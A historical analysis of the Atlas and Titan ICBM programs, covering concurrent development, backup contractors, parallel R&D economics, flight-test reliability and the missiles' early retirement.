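The general category covered a training program, handling equipment, and the location and construction of the first operational base. These were on the schedule in 1954, months before Convair started building a missile of the new design.

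Managers revised the dates continually as work slipped or problems appeared. Contractors and officers filed short status reports every week and longer ones every month, and an officer used them to update master schedules on the walls of a guarded control room. Once a month, Schriever and his top staff reviewed the whole program at meetings called "Black Saturdays". Anything that might delay the program got a red flag. Johnson thinks the reports were useful mainly because writing them made managers check their facts and admit problems. After one bad run of delays and misfirings, Schriever gave each of his missile directors a small figurine with a miserable face and told them not to return it until they had a successful flight.

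### What started before what

The calendar gave only the intentions. The table below sets what happened against the first Atlas flight, on 11 June 1957.

| Step | Date | Compared with first flight |
|---|---|---|
| Convair starts building missiles | February 1955 | 28 months before |
| Directive sets the size of the first force | December 1955 | 17 months before |
| Convair delivers the first missile | August 1956 | 9 months before |
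| Two test pads in Florida are ready | End of 1956 | 5 months before |
| Work starts on facilities for operational missiles | May 1957 | 1 month before |
| Air Force chooses a base in Wyoming | August 1957 | 2 months after |
| Strategic Air Command takes over training | January 1958 | Nearly 7 months after |
| First flight of the operational model | April 1959 | 22 months after |
| Air Force declares Atlas operational | September 1959 | 27 months after |

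Convair started cutting metal five months before detailed guidance specifications were due, and eight months before the first frozen nose cone design was due. It could do this because the early test missiles needed neither. The planners had considered building separate vehicles to test guidance, propulsion and other subsystems, but knew from other programs that new problems appear when the parts first work together. They had also considered flying the complete missile from the start, but that would have delayed the first flight until every part was ready, and a failure might have left them with only a few seconds of data and thousands of parts to suspect.

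The designers started with the planned missile and removed parts until they had the simplest version that could fly, the Atlas A. It had the booster engines and a dummy nose cone, but not the main engine that would keep burning after the boosters dropped away. The Atlas B added that engine and working guidance. The C improved on the B, and the D was the first in operational form. Convair prepared each model while the previous one was still flying, so research, testing and production overlapped in the same factory. This meant that lessons from an A flight could be used in the B only if they arrived in time.

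Officials decided how many missiles to field before either the Atlas or the Titan had flown. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* records a directive of 28 December 1955 that called for 120 missiles on three bases by January 1960. In 1956 Donald Quarles, by then Secretary of the Air Force, sent the plan back as too expensive, and Schriever cut 40 missiles. In March 1957 President Eisenhower approved 40 Atlas missiles and 40 Titans. They made the cut to save money, since there were no flight results yet to base it on.

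The Air Force knew that the first missiles would have faults. When General Thomas White, its vice chief of staff, assigned responsibility for the first operational force in November 1955, he accepted that the ICBM would "probably incorporate certain marginal technical features". Gardner had been willing to go further, suggesting an emergency force by 1958 in which company engineers, rather than airmen, would fire the missiles. Colleagues jokingly called it a "PhD type" capability.

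Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, took over responsibility for training and deploying the missile units on 1 January 1958, two weeks after the first fully successful Atlas flight.

### One change, from the pump to the classroom

Suppose that in 1958 a turbopump in one of the engines starts to vibrate more than its specification allows. Butz uses this fault as an example of how far a change could spread, but the details that follow are invented.

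North American redesigns the pump. The new one is heavier and sits differently, so Convair has to alter the frame that holds the engine and scrap the tooling for the old frame. The makers of the guidance and the nose cone have to check whether their equipment can stand the vibration. Workers have to retrofit the missiles already built, whether they are in the factory, in Florida or at a base. The launch-site equipment for servicing the engine no longer fits and needs rebuilding. The Air Force rewrites the maintenance manual and retrains the crews who learned the old procedure.

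According to Butz, the change might affect the engine, the structure, the auxiliary systems and even the warhead. Johnson adds the tooling, the finished missiles, the ground equipment and the training. He reports that this did happen on a large scale, as factories threw out tooling, the Air Force rebuilt bases and crews retrained. By his account the extra cost was tremendous, though he doesn't divide it among these causes.

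In a sequential program, fixing the same fault would require a new pump, a new frame and more testing, but there would be no finished force or base to modify and no crew to retrain. Likewise, the largest change in the history of Atlas, from five engines to three, was probably also one of the cheapest, because in 1954 the missile was still mostly on paper.

Concurrency needed good procedures for handling changes, and Butz argues that it worked because the program developed them. Johnson shows, however, that they came late. In the rush to fix problems, people modified missiles on the launch pad without recording the changes. The Air Force set up formal change boards to approve and track every alteration only after failures.

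### Building bases for an unfinished missile

The rework is easiest to see at the bases, because outside contractors built them and recorded every change they could charge for. In 1959, missile work made up over 40 percent of the military construction budget. Air & Space Forces Magazine estimates that about a quarter of the $8 billion spent on Atlas went to designing and developing the missile, and the rest to launch facilities. That split can't be quite right, since it leaves nothing for manufacturing the missiles, but construction was clearly a very large part of the cost.

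A launch site also had to meet stricter standards than an ordinary building. Liquid oxygen can explode on contact with dirt or grease, so the pipes at the Florida test site had to be almost surgically clean. Workers scrubbed them with steel brushes, flushed out the grease, treated them with acid, rinsed them with purified water and dried them with nitrogen. The specifications allowed no foreign particle larger than 150 microns, or about 1/170 of an inch. Replacing a finished pipe because someone had moved a valve was therefore expensive.

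The construction magazine Engineering News-Record (ENR) blamed concurrency for constant changes to the specifications. One anonymous source told the magazine that winning the bidding for an ICBM base was "really a permit to negotiate change orders", which are instructions to alter the work after the contract is signed, usually with a new price.

At Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, the George A. Fuller Company was building six Atlas launchers under an $11.7 million contract. It received 110 changes to the specifications, which added $5 million or $6 million (43 to 51 percent of the original price), but the Air Force extended the completion date by only 30 days.

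This is a clear example of Gardner's policy of buying time with money. But it is only one contract at one base, and ENR does not say how many of the 110 changes meant tearing out finished work and how many added something new. Still, a price increase of about half suggests that the bidders built something quite different from what they had priced. The Air Corps had the same problem with aircraft in the 1920s.

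The sites also varied a good deal, so builders who had learned to make one kind soon had to make another. The first operational Atlas D missiles stood in the open beside service towers, and later ones lay flat in shelters that gave no protection against a nuclear blast. The Air Force put the Atlas E under earthen roofs designed to withstand a blast pressure of 25 pounds per square inch, and the Atlas F underground in structures designed for 100. As late as July 1959, the Air Force's missile committee switched one planned squadron from the 25-pound design to the 100-pound design.

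Spending did not keep every base on schedule. In 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates criticized Air Force and Army Corps of Engineers commanders for the delays. Brigadier General William Leonard, the deputy commander of the missile division, blamed inexperienced contractors, a shortage of skilled workers, late equipment deliveries and disputes between unions. At Warren, plumbers and steamfitters walked out for five days, and 500 other workers also stopped work. At several sites the building unions argued with the missile makers over who should install which equipment.

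Leonard left design changes off his list. His own organization was ordering them, so his account is probably incomplete, and some of the equipment may have been late because its design kept changing. The Corps considered replacing sealed bids with negotiated contracts to speed up the work, but compromised by letting only a limited number of approved firms bid. Negotiation would probably have suited the work better, since it makes little sense to fix a price while the design is still changing.

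### Operational in September 1959

The Air Force accepted Atlas on 1 September 1959, and General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, declared it operational about a week later. On 9 September one of his crews launched an Atlas D from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, with Schriever's officers and company engineers standing by to help. Three nuclear-armed missiles were on alert there by 31 October.

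A plan approved in October 1957 had called for the first three launchers to be operational by July 1959, so the program was about two months late. The Federation of American Scientists attributes a 60-day delay to poor test flights in the first half of 1959. This was unusually close to schedule for a weapons program. But the force was very small at first, and the first full squadron did not have all its missiles armed until 1960.

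The model that Power declared operational had first flown less than five months earlier, on 14 April 1959. It had met all its test objectives by August. Months before that, builders had finished one operational launch complex at Vandenberg, started a second, and begun building launchers for squadrons at Warren and at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska.

The same thing happened with the next model, the Atlas E. Before the end of 1959 the Air Force started construction for two more squadrons, at Fairchild in Washington State and Forbes in Kansas, and that December it planned to equip both with the Atlas E. The missile did not fly until October 1960, and its first successful test was the fourth attempt, in February 1961.

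## Backup contractors and a second missile as insurance

The Atlas schedule left little room for any one part to fail. If the nose cone had failed in 1958, Convair would have been building missiles that couldn't deliver a warhead, while other contractors built their launchers and the Air Force trained crews to fire them. The Air Force would have kept paying for all this while a new contractor started from nothing. A second nose cone, already half developed, would have shortened the wait.

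### Two contractors for one part

Schriever's organization paid for two development efforts wherever it judged the risk to be high, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. For example, General Electric was developing the Mark 3 nose cone, or re-entry vehicle, for Atlas, while Avco worked on the Mark 4 as a backup.

Stumpf (2025), in *Journal of the Air Force Historical Foundation*, describes Avco's work on the Mark 4. Arthur Kantrowitz of Cornell University tested models of it in a shock tube, which has two chambers separated by a thin barrier. Gas pressure builds in the first chamber until the barrier bursts, and the gas rushing into the second briefly reaches speeds and temperatures that the wind tunnels of the time could not produce. In 1956 Kantrowitz left Cornell to run Avco's research laboratory. There he led work on ablative materials, which protect a nose cone by wearing away and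 carrying off the heat.

Test flights in 1959 showed that General Electric's Mark 3 worked. The money spent on Avco was still useful, because Titan I used Avco's Mark 4 and the early Minuteman missiles used later Avco designs.

The Air Force had already hired other backup suppliers for Atlas components, and when it started Titan, it also moved many of them to the new missile. This saved time in choosing Titan's contractors but left Atlas with fewer backups.

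### A second missile

In the autumn of 1954 nobody could predict which parts of the Atlas design would work. The most worrying part was the pressurized tank, which critics feared would not withstand the acceleration soon after launch. The Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board had recommended an alternative missile that July, and in October Schriever proposed a two-stage missile as a backup. The formal request went to Air Force headquarters in March 1955. Harold Talbott, the Secretary of the Air Force, approved it in late April, and by October the Glenn L. Martin Company had the contract for the airframe.

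Martin gave Titan a conventional structure that could stand up without pressure. According to *Martin SM-68/HGM-25/LGM-25 Titan*, this made the missile heavier, so it needed two stages. Atlas lit all its engines on the ground, but Titan had to drop its first stage and light the second in flight, which added a risk. This was a good trade for insurance, because neither a weak tank nor a second stage that failed to light would stop both missiles.

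Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that, besides insurance, supporters of a second missile expected competition to stimulate the airframe companies. They also thought that a program free to take greater technical risks might produce a much better missile. In their view, the Air Force would probably have given Atlas two stages too if it had not needed the missile so soon.

The Eisenhower administration wanted new missile plants away from the coasts, partly to make them harder to destroy in an attack. Gardner asked Talbott to exempt the second missile because the policy would slow it down. Talbott approved the missile but refused the exemption. Martin built Titan in Denver, so the two missiles at least did not depend on the same factory or city.

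### The cost dispute

The main objection to Titan was that it duplicated Atlas, doubling the basic cost of the missile effort without adding much to the country's defenses. Gardner replied that parallel development insured against failure and gained time through competition.

"Doubled" is an exaggeration if the Air Force was going to buy the same number of missiles anyway. In that case each Titan took the place of another Atlas, and the extra cost was mainly a second round of design, testing, tooling and training. If Titan's design and development cost about as much as the magazine's rough estimate for Atlas, the duplication cost roughly $2 billion, well short of the cost of a second Atlas program.

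The objection nearly succeeded in 1956. Donald Quarles, who had replaced Talbott, thought one of the missiles redundant, according to the National Park Service. That September, a council of senior Air Force officers favored dropping Titan. Schriever argued that this might delay Atlas, because the two programs' subsystem tests were closely connected. The council agreed to take that year's cut of 40 missiles from Atlas instead. Two months later, to cut the budget further, Schriever stretched out Titan's schedule, reduced its nose cone tests and canceled North American's work on an engine for it.

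In the summer of 1957 the administration lowered Titan's priority again. On 5 October, the day after Sputnik's launch, Defense Secretary Wilson approved a plan for four squadrons of each missile.

By the following spring the case for Titan had changed. In an internal memo, *Rationale for Concurrent Development of Titan ICC Force and Minuteman System* (1958), Colonel B. P. Blasingame, who directed the Titan program, gave seven arguments for keeping it alongside Minuteman. Titan could carry a warhead of up to 5,500 pounds for 5,500 nautical miles, and it would be the first sizable missile force in protected underground bases. He added that officers could point out, "for certain audiences", that canceling Titan would bring pressure to rush Minuteman. None of the seven arguments was that Atlas, which had flown successfully three months before, might fail.

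These were sales points, and Blasingame wrote that nobody should use the memo in writing outside the command. He expected the Titan force to remain effective for 10 to 15 years. Titan I was on alert only from 1962 to 1965, according to the Warren Museum's *Titan I*, but the improved Titan II served until 1987.

### When to run designs in parallel

RAND's economists, who were among the critics of concurrency, also made the best theoretical case for backups. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended running several projects side by side in the early, cheaper stages of development and dropping the weaker ones as test results came in. This approach is most worthwhile when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system.

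The atomic bomb program had worked this way. In 1942 American officials were supporting five methods of producing the explosive material, each expected to cost about $100 million. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, notes that the officials' ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the two favorites in December 1941, but it proved so difficult that officials canceled its production plant less than a year later.

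Scherer also sets out the example from Nelson's 1961 paper. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each has a 40 percent chance of proving to be a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. The Air Force can still make a poor design work, but that needs another $100 million and 50 months. With several prototypes, the Air Force finishes one good design if it finds any, and otherwise one of the poor ones.

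With one prototype, the expected cost in millions of dollars is 10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100) = 90. With two, the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the expected cost is 20 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100) = 88. The same method gives the rest of the table. The last column adds $1 million for each month of waiting, the value Nelson put on delay.

| Prototypes at once | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
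|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

A second prototype saves time and money because it often spares the Air Force from finishing a poor design. Scherer recalls Schriever insisting, at a meeting in the early 1960s, that the quickest approach was always the cheapest. That holds for the second prototype in this example, but the third costs $2.8 million more while saving about four months.

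Scherer objected that Nelson left out the option of trying prototypes one after another. The Air Force could build one prototype and build another only if the last was poor, up to a limit of three. That lowers the expected cost to $80.4 million but takes 65.7 months. It saves $10.4 million compared with building three at once but takes about 19 months longer, so parallel work is worthwhile only if saving a month is worth more than about $540,000. Officials who believed that a missile gap might invite a Soviet attack would have valued a month at far more than that.

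In Nelson's example, then, the Air Force makes its choice after spending only $10 million on each design. The Titan program did not stay cheap long enough to follow that advice. When Atlas first flew successfully, in December 1957, Titan was more than a year from its first flight, but the Air Force already planned to field four Titan squadrons and had chosen a base for the missile in Colorado. Concurrency makes a backup more valuable, but it also makes the backup expensive sooner, because each design gets its own factory and bases before tests can show which one to drop.

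Officials still had reasons to keep Titan in 1958. Minuteman was unproven, and they wanted to see it work before giving up anything else. Titan could also carry heavier warheads than Atlas and had more room for improvement. Scherer found that parallel work makes more sense when the second success is useful in its own right. But by the time Titan flew, it had already largely served its purpose as insurance against the Atlas tank collapsing.

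### How independent was Titan?

A backup is worth much less if it can fail for the same reason as the original. Suppose two designs each have a 60 percent chance of working. If their failures are independent, there is a 16 percent chance (0.4 × 0.4) that both fail and an 84 percent chance that at least one works.

Now suppose that half of each design's 40 percent risk comes from a shared cause, such as a warhead that turns out too heavy for either missile. The shared cause then has a 20 percent chance of making both fail. In the other 80 percent of cases, each design has a 25 percent chance of failing for reasons of its own, which keeps its total risk at 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.25) = 0.4. The chance that at least one works is 0.8 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.75.

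With a shared cause of failure, the second design adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 24. A third would raise the chance to 94 percent if failures were independent, but only to 79 percent with the shared cause. Adding more designs could never raise it above 80 percent, and alignment techniques with a common weakness would also face a limit.

Nobody can put real percentages on Atlas and Titan, but it is possible to see which risks they shared.

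| Risk | Atlas | Titan I | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank collapses | Thin skin, stiff only under pressure | Conventional structure | No |
| Upper stage fails to light | All engines lit on the ground | Second stage lit in flight | No |
| Re-entry vehicle fails | General Electric, with Avco as backup | Avco | Only if Atlas needed its backup |
| Light hydrogen warhead arrives late | Needed it | Needed it | Yes |
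| Accident while loading liquid oxygen | Loaded just before launch | Loaded just before launch | Yes |
| Management misses a fault | Schriever's organization | Schriever's organization | Yes |

Liquid oxygen was the clearest shared weakness. Crews could not keep it inside either missile, so they had to pump it in during the countdown. Atlas needed about 18,600 gallons in under five minutes, and Neufeld writes that a chance spark could set off an explosion. Titan I had the same problem, and one blew up at Vandenberg in December 1960 after its elevator dropped it, fully fueled, back into the silo. Loading also took time, a serious drawback in a weapon that might have only minutes to escape an attack. If Atlas had proved too slow or too dangerous to fuel, Titan I would have been a poor replacement.

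The remedy was storable propellant, a pair of liquids that can stay in the missile's tanks. Scientists recommended research on it in August 1957, according to the GAO, Congress's auditing agency. A scientific committee recommended it for Titan the following January. The Air Force adopted it for Titan II, which became operational in June 1963, more than a year after Titan I.

Shared suppliers were a smaller problem. Atlas and Titan mostly had different contractors, but Avco was the first choice for Titan's nose cone and the backup for Atlas's. If General Electric's nose cone for Atlas had failed, both missiles would have depended on Avco's.

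Test practice was more closely shared. Martin tested Titan in the same order as Convair tested Atlas, from simple versions to complete ones. Schriever's claim that canceling Titan might delay Atlas also suggests that the two programs were closely connected, though he was defending his budget when he made it. Engineers on one missile could learn from tests of the other, and Scherer counts that kind of learning as an argument for parallel work. But bad habits could spread the same way. If the organization let people change missiles on the launch pad without recording it, having a second missile gave no protection against that problem.

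Titan was therefore nearly independent insurance against the failure that had worried the advisers in 1954, but weak insurance against trouble with fueling or management. The same decision also led to better insurance against fueling trouble. The April 1955 directive that authorized Titan required the Air Force to evaluate every possible approach to a shorter-range missile, which gave Schriever's officers a reason to look again at solid propellants. A year later they had four contractors doing feasibility studies, long before anyone had to build a factory or a base, and that research led to Minuteman.

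## How early Atlas and Titan missiles failed, in tests and on alert

Titan gave the Air Force a backup in case Atlas never worked. It helped less with the problem that actually arose, which was that both missiles worked only some of the time. Reliability measures this as the probability that a system does its job when needed.

According to Johnson, Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers calculated that for an ICBM to succeed 50 percent of the time in war, it would have to succeed in 90 percent of flights in ideal test conditions. They were allowing for four of every nine missiles that would have worked on the test range to fail in war.

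### Why flights could not prove it

A missile works only if all its main parts do. Suppose it has four equally reliable subsystems, say the airframe, engines, guidance and nose cone, and their failures are independent. For the missile to work 90 percent of the time, each subsystem must work about 97.5 percent of the time, since 0.975 × 0.975 × 0.975 × 0.975 is about 0.90.

Smaller parts had to be even more reliable. *Missile Procurement, Air Force* (1961) is the transcript of a House hearing, and in the copy used here someone has apparently written the censored figures back in by hand. Major General Thomas Gerrity, who commanded the Air Force's Ballistic Systems Division, set reliability targets there of 99.4 percent for the airframe and 98.8 percent for the controls. (The copy has 87.4 percent for propulsion, which must be a slip for 97.4, because a missile can't be 90 percent reliable if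 its engines work only 87.4 percent of the time.) A capacitor, a small electronic component, had to reach 99.87 percent. If a missile depended on a hundred parts that good, at least one of them would fail in about 12 percent of flights.

Flight tests could not show that a subsystem was this good. Take an engine that works exactly 97 percent of the time. Its chance of getting through *n* tests without a failure is 0.97ⁿ. To be 90 percent confident that an engine is at least that reliable, the testers need a run so long that a worse engine would get through it less than one time in ten. That means finding the *n* at which 0.97ⁿ drops below 0.10:

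*n* = ln(0.10) / ln(0.97) ≈ 75.6

So they need 76 tests without a failure, or 129 if one test fails. The first three series of Atlas test missiles made 24 flights in total. The engineers were also changing the missile between flights, and strictly speaking each important change restarts the count.

Ramo-Wooldridge instead had every component and subsystem tested on the ground before anyone assembled the missile. Engineers used flights to find out how the parts behaved together, which is why the Atlas A flew with little on board and each later series added more. Ground tests were cheap enough to repeat, and Gerrity spoke of "literally millions" of them on parts such as capacitors and resistors. From the Atlas D onward, engineers stressed components until they broke. They used vacuum chambers and vibration tables to imitate flight and ran "captive tests", in which they fired the engines while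 holding the missile down.

This was sensible, but it finds only the faults that the ground equipment can reproduce. Gerrity showed the committee a chart on which reliability rose during each stage of testing and then fell at the start of the next. It fell when engineers joined components into a subsystem, when captive tests began, when flight tests began, and when Strategic Air Command's crews took over.

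Thor, the Air Force's shorter-range missile, gives some idea of what happened without the ground tests. The original plan had flights starting two months after the first captive test. But the Air Force moved the flights forward by seven months, and the test stands were ten months late, partly because of an argument over who would pay for them. As a result, Thor first flew 16 months before anyone had captive-tested an assembled missile, according to GAO's *Findings Resulting From Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960). In the same period, the Army captive-tested every Jupiter missile before flight and had better results. The ground tests may not fully explain the difference, because von Braun's group, which developed Jupiter, had been launching rockets for twenty years.

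### The flight record

The first Atlas lost thrust about 24 seconds after launch on 11 June 1957. It made what Cleary's *The 6555th*, a history of the Air Force's launch unit at Cape Canaveral, calls a "couple of loops" and fell through its own trail of fire before the safety officer blew it up. The missile stayed in one piece through the loops, which was mildly encouraging for anyone worried about its thin tank. The second Atlas also lost its engines, but the third worked when it was launched in December.

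| Series | Test flights | Flights | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas A | June 1957 – June 1958 | 8 | 3 |
| Atlas B | July 1958 – February 1959 | 10 | 6 |
| Atlas C | December 1958 – August 1959 | 6 | 3 or 4 |
| Atlas D | From April 1959 | About 41 | About 28 (68 percent) |

The figures for the A and D series come from Johnson, who gives a percentage and a number of failures for the D series, from which the totals can be calculated. The B and C figures come from Cleary's descriptions of the launches. The doubt about the C series probably concerns a missile that stayed on course after its guidance failed. Johnson understates the B and C results by calling them similar to those of the A series. Most B and C flights worked, even though the missiles were more complicated.

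The first three missiles in the D series, the version the Air Force meant to put on alert, exploded within three minutes of launch, in April, May and June of 1959. The next two, in July and August, succeeded. So when the Air Force accepted Atlas on 1 September, the operational model had succeeded in two of its five flights. A missile that was 90 percent reliable would have less than a 1 percent chance of failing three or more times in five flights. The engineers had been fixing faults between flights, so the missile was better in September than in April, but two successes were very little evidence of how much better. Eight more flew from the Cape by the end of the year, of which five were very successful and three met some of their objectives.

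Gerrity told the House committee that a program would go ahead as long as its early flights were about 70 percent reliable, while engineers worked on the remaining problems. He called this an objective, and not a firm one, so it was not a gate, a condition that a program must meet before its next step. The Atlas D would not have met the 70 percent figure in September 1959.

Johnson's list of what went wrong in the D series is surprising for a missile rushed into production.

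| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Random failure of a part | 5 |
| Mistakes by people | 4 |
| Engine trouble | 2 |
| Design flaw | 2 |

The usual worry about concurrency is that the factory will build a faulty design before tests expose the fault. Only two of these thirteen failures clearly fit that description, or four if the engine problems were also design faults. In the other nine, the design may have been sound, and somebody had made a part badly or mishandled the missile. This partly defends the overlapped schedule, but people who are hurrying make more mistakes, and "random" may only mean that the investigators never found the cause.

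Defects in the turbopump that Atlas, Thor and Jupiter shared show clearly the harm that overlap could do. Beginning in late 1957, they caused the loss of eight missiles. The Army stopped flying Jupiter in February 1958, resumed in May after its engineers had corrected the problem, and had no more turbopump failures. The Air Force kept flying its missiles. In May it arranged to fit better bearing retainers in engines still on the production line, but decided not to change those in finished missiles. It then lost another Atlas (probably the B-series missile that broke up on 18 September) and another Thor. It sent the remaining pumps or engines back to the factory only after those losses.

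GAO concluded that the Air Force could have prevented both losses without delaying the tests. It acknowledged that deciding whether to keep flying or stop to fix problems is difficult. But in this case the engineers had already found the fault and approved the repair, and the Army's answer had required a pause of about three months.

### Explosions at Vandenberg

In March 1960 an Atlas exploded at Vandenberg while crews were loading its propellant, and destroyed its test facilities. In December the first Titan I test vehicle at Vandenberg exploded in an elevator accident and also destroyed its test facilities.

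Titan I crews had to fuel the missile underground and raise it to the surface on an elevator to launch, because nobody was sure in time that a large liquid-fueled missile could survive being fired from inside a silo. The noise might destroy the guidance system, and the exhaust was at 5,000 degrees Fahrenheit. Colonel John McCoy, the Titan program director, told the House committee that the engineers were not certain enough to commit the first squadrons to launching from inside the silo. On 3 May 1961, five months after the accident, engineers fired a Titan that way at Vandenberg. It flew perfectly, and the measured sound and temperatures almost exactly matched their calculations. By then the Titan I bases were well under way, with elevators, so only Titan II was built to launch from inside its silo.

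Apart from the explosion, Titan I was a little more reliable than Atlas. Johnson puts its reliability around 1960 at 66 percent, compared with roughly 50 percent for Atlas. McCoy was less confident about the Titan I missiles going to the bases, and expected their reliability to start at about 50 percent and reach about 70 percent by the sixth squadron.

### How reliable was a missile on its launch pad?

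The people who should have known gave very different answers.

| Figure | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Near 80 percent | The Air Force, to Congress, about 1960 | An estimate of missile reliability |
| 56 percent | Colonel Ray Soper, April 1960 | His own estimate of the true figure |
| Zero | Strategic Air Command, October 1960 | The Atlas missiles it had held for a year |
| 70 percent, or 84 with partial successes | General Gerrity, May 1961 | 231 launches of Atlas, Titan, Minuteman and Thor |
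| About 50 percent | Lieutenant General Mark Bradley, May 1961 | An estimate for missiles on their pads |

Soper, one of Schriever's deputies, had looked into the figure given to Congress and called it "optimistically inaccurate". Johnson doesn't say how the Air Force arrived at it, but it may have counted partial successes. Of the 231 launches in Gerrity's figures a year later, 159 were complete successes and 34 were partial ones, which together make about 84 percent. Engineers can learn from a test that meets half its objectives, but a warhead that lands halfway to its target has failed.

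Strategic Air Command gave the most alarming figure, telling Air Force headquarters that it had had "zero probability" of launching an Atlas and hitting a target since receiving its first one. This wasn't literally true, because one of its crews had fired an Atlas in September 1959 that came down within a mile of its aiming point, though company engineers had helped. The command also had a reason to play down the missiles, since it flew the bombers they might replace, and in the same message it recommended a dramatic increase in the B-52 fleet. Still, when its crews began launching without the engineers' help, their results were about as bad as it had claimed.

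Bradley, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for materiel, had no obvious reason to understate the missiles' performance, since he was asking Congress to buy more of them. Representative Weaver asked why missiles on alert should perform worse than test missiles when the Air Force had learned so much from the tests. Bradley replied that the test firings were done by people who had worked with the missile throughout its development, while at a base the Air Force had to combine the missile with new launch pads, production equipment and Strategic Air Command's own crews. His estimate of 50 percent is the best single one, because it concerns missiles on alert and because he gave it while another general was showing the committee a higher number.

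It also leaves out the missiles that were not ready to launch. Gerrity said that 22 of the 27 operational Atlas missiles were in working order that day. If half of those had reached their targets, the 27 missiles would have delivered about 11 warheads, assuming none were lost to a Soviet attack.

Reliability also differed between early and later missiles. Colonel John Zoeckler, who ran the Atlas program, said that the Atlas F contract called for 85 percent reliability and that Atlas was unlikely to reach 90 percent without far more money. The early squadrons would stay less reliable than the later ones unless the Air Force paid to modify their missiles, and it had not decided whether to do so for the first Titan squadrons. This was a direct result of concurrency. The Air Force got its first missiles years earlier than a sequential program would have delivered them, but they fell further behind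 with each improvement made to the missiles still in production.

Outsiders had trouble checking any of these numbers. The Air Force refused to give GAO its internal reviews of progress and problems. By GAO's account, the Air Force argued that the records were privileged and that the executive branch could withhold them, not that releasing them would harm military security.

### Golden Ram

Convair's staff had trained Strategic Air Command's crews to launch Atlas at Vandenberg, and in September 1960 the Air Force presumed the crews were ready to take over. The first five launches the crews directed were "dismal failures", according to the San Diego Air & Space Museum's *Operational Readiness, Brief Deployment Then Stand-Down*. If each launch had had a 50 percent chance of success, the chance of five failures in a row would have been about 3 percent.

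Surviving records show what went wrong in two launches by Air Force crews that autumn. On 12 September the sustainer, the engine that keeps burning after the boosters drop away, lost thrust, according to *Atlas Missile 47D*. On 12 October heat ruined a connection on a line that sensed the pressure in the liquid-oxygen tank, and *Atlas Missile 81D* reports that the tank then overpressurized. Neither failure seems to have been a crew error. Convair's engineers might have caught these faults before launch, or their own launches might have failed too.

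Four investigations followed in about six months.

In November 1960 an Air Force board blamed inadequate testing and training, and poor control over quality and hardware changes. Its members came from the commands that developed, bought and operated the missiles, so it included both sides of the quarrel. In December, after the Titan explosion, Defense Secretary Gates asked for an inquiry from outside the Air Force, which a group of Pentagon analysts carried out. A Senate subcommittee held hearings the following spring and found the testing schedules too optimistic. In a May 1961 study, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering also criticized the rushed testing. The inquiries had different sponsors, which makes their agreement about the testing more convincing.

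The November board also recommended Golden Ram, a program of extra tests and better procedures. It ran until August 1961 and gave the crews simpler documents and intensive training. The Air Force was tightening its control over changes to the missiles at the same time. Schriever required five successful launches in a row before the program could end, with Strategic Air Command's crews doing the last two alone. The crews met this requirement.

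If the crews had fired exactly five missiles and all had worked, the testers could have been 90 percent confident that reliability was above 63 percent, because a missile with 63 percent reliability has only about a 10 percent chance of succeeding five times in a row. That bound is far below 90 percent reliability, but above Bradley's estimate. Five successes are weaker evidence if the crews could keep trying until they managed five in a row. A missile that works half the time has about a one-in-four chance of such a run in twenty launches. The last two successes, the only ones without Convair's help, would be quite likely even for a mediocre missile.

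Schriever could hardly have asked for many more successful launches in a row. Showing 90 percent reliability with the same confidence would have taken twenty-two, and each launch used up a missile that the Air Force had built to stand on alert. Five in a row was a reasonable check that crews could launch the missile at all, which was the urgent question in the autumn of 1960.

### Silo fires and early retirement

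By the end of 1962 all thirteen Atlas squadrons were operational. The missiles still had problems, especially the Atlas F, which crews fueled inside the silo. Between June 1963 and May 1964 four Atlas F sites, three near Roswell, New Mexico, and one in Oklahoma, exploded and burned while crews were practicing loading liquid oxygen. Everyone got out alive. The Air Force repaired none of the sites, so it lost 4 of its 72 operational Atlas F silos.

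In April 1964, five years after the Atlas D first flew, a stuck valve kept one engine of an Atlas F from starting during a training launch at Vandenberg. The missile fell over and exploded, according to *Atlas Missile 3F*.

By then the Air Force was preparing to scrap the whole force. It had planned to keep the Atlas D until 1967, but began taking Atlas missiles off alert in May 1964 and had nearly finished by the following March. It retired the Titan I at the same time. The last of the Atlas F squadrons had been operational for little more than two years.

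The Air Force retired Atlas and Titan I mainly for reasons other than unreliability. A U.S. Space Force history describes them as less efficient and less economical than the newer Minuteman. The San Diego Air & Space Museum points to the time crews needed to raise, fuel and launch an Atlas, which the National Park Service's *The Atlas Missile* puts at about 15 minutes for the D and E and 10 for the F. More years of testing would have made Atlas more reliable, but crews would still have had to load liquid oxygen before launch. The Air Force scrapped 41 of the retired missiles before someone realized they could launch satellites, and then saved the rest for that use.

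### Did an unreliable missile still deter?

The San Diego museum says that Atlas "executed its mission flawlessly", meaning that it helped to prevent a nuclear war. A deterrent's mission is to persuade an enemy not to attack, and a missile can do that without being launched.

Brigadier General Charles Terhune, who had been Schriever's technical director, was much less comfortable. In April 1960 he wrote that he seriously doubted whether the Air Force could let this equipment stand as a true deterrent while knowing its shortcomings. He compared missiles with aircraft, whose faults come out over many flights because the crews want to stay alive. Nobody had that reason to exercise a missile, and he wrote that "there is even a tendency to leave it alone so it won't blow up."

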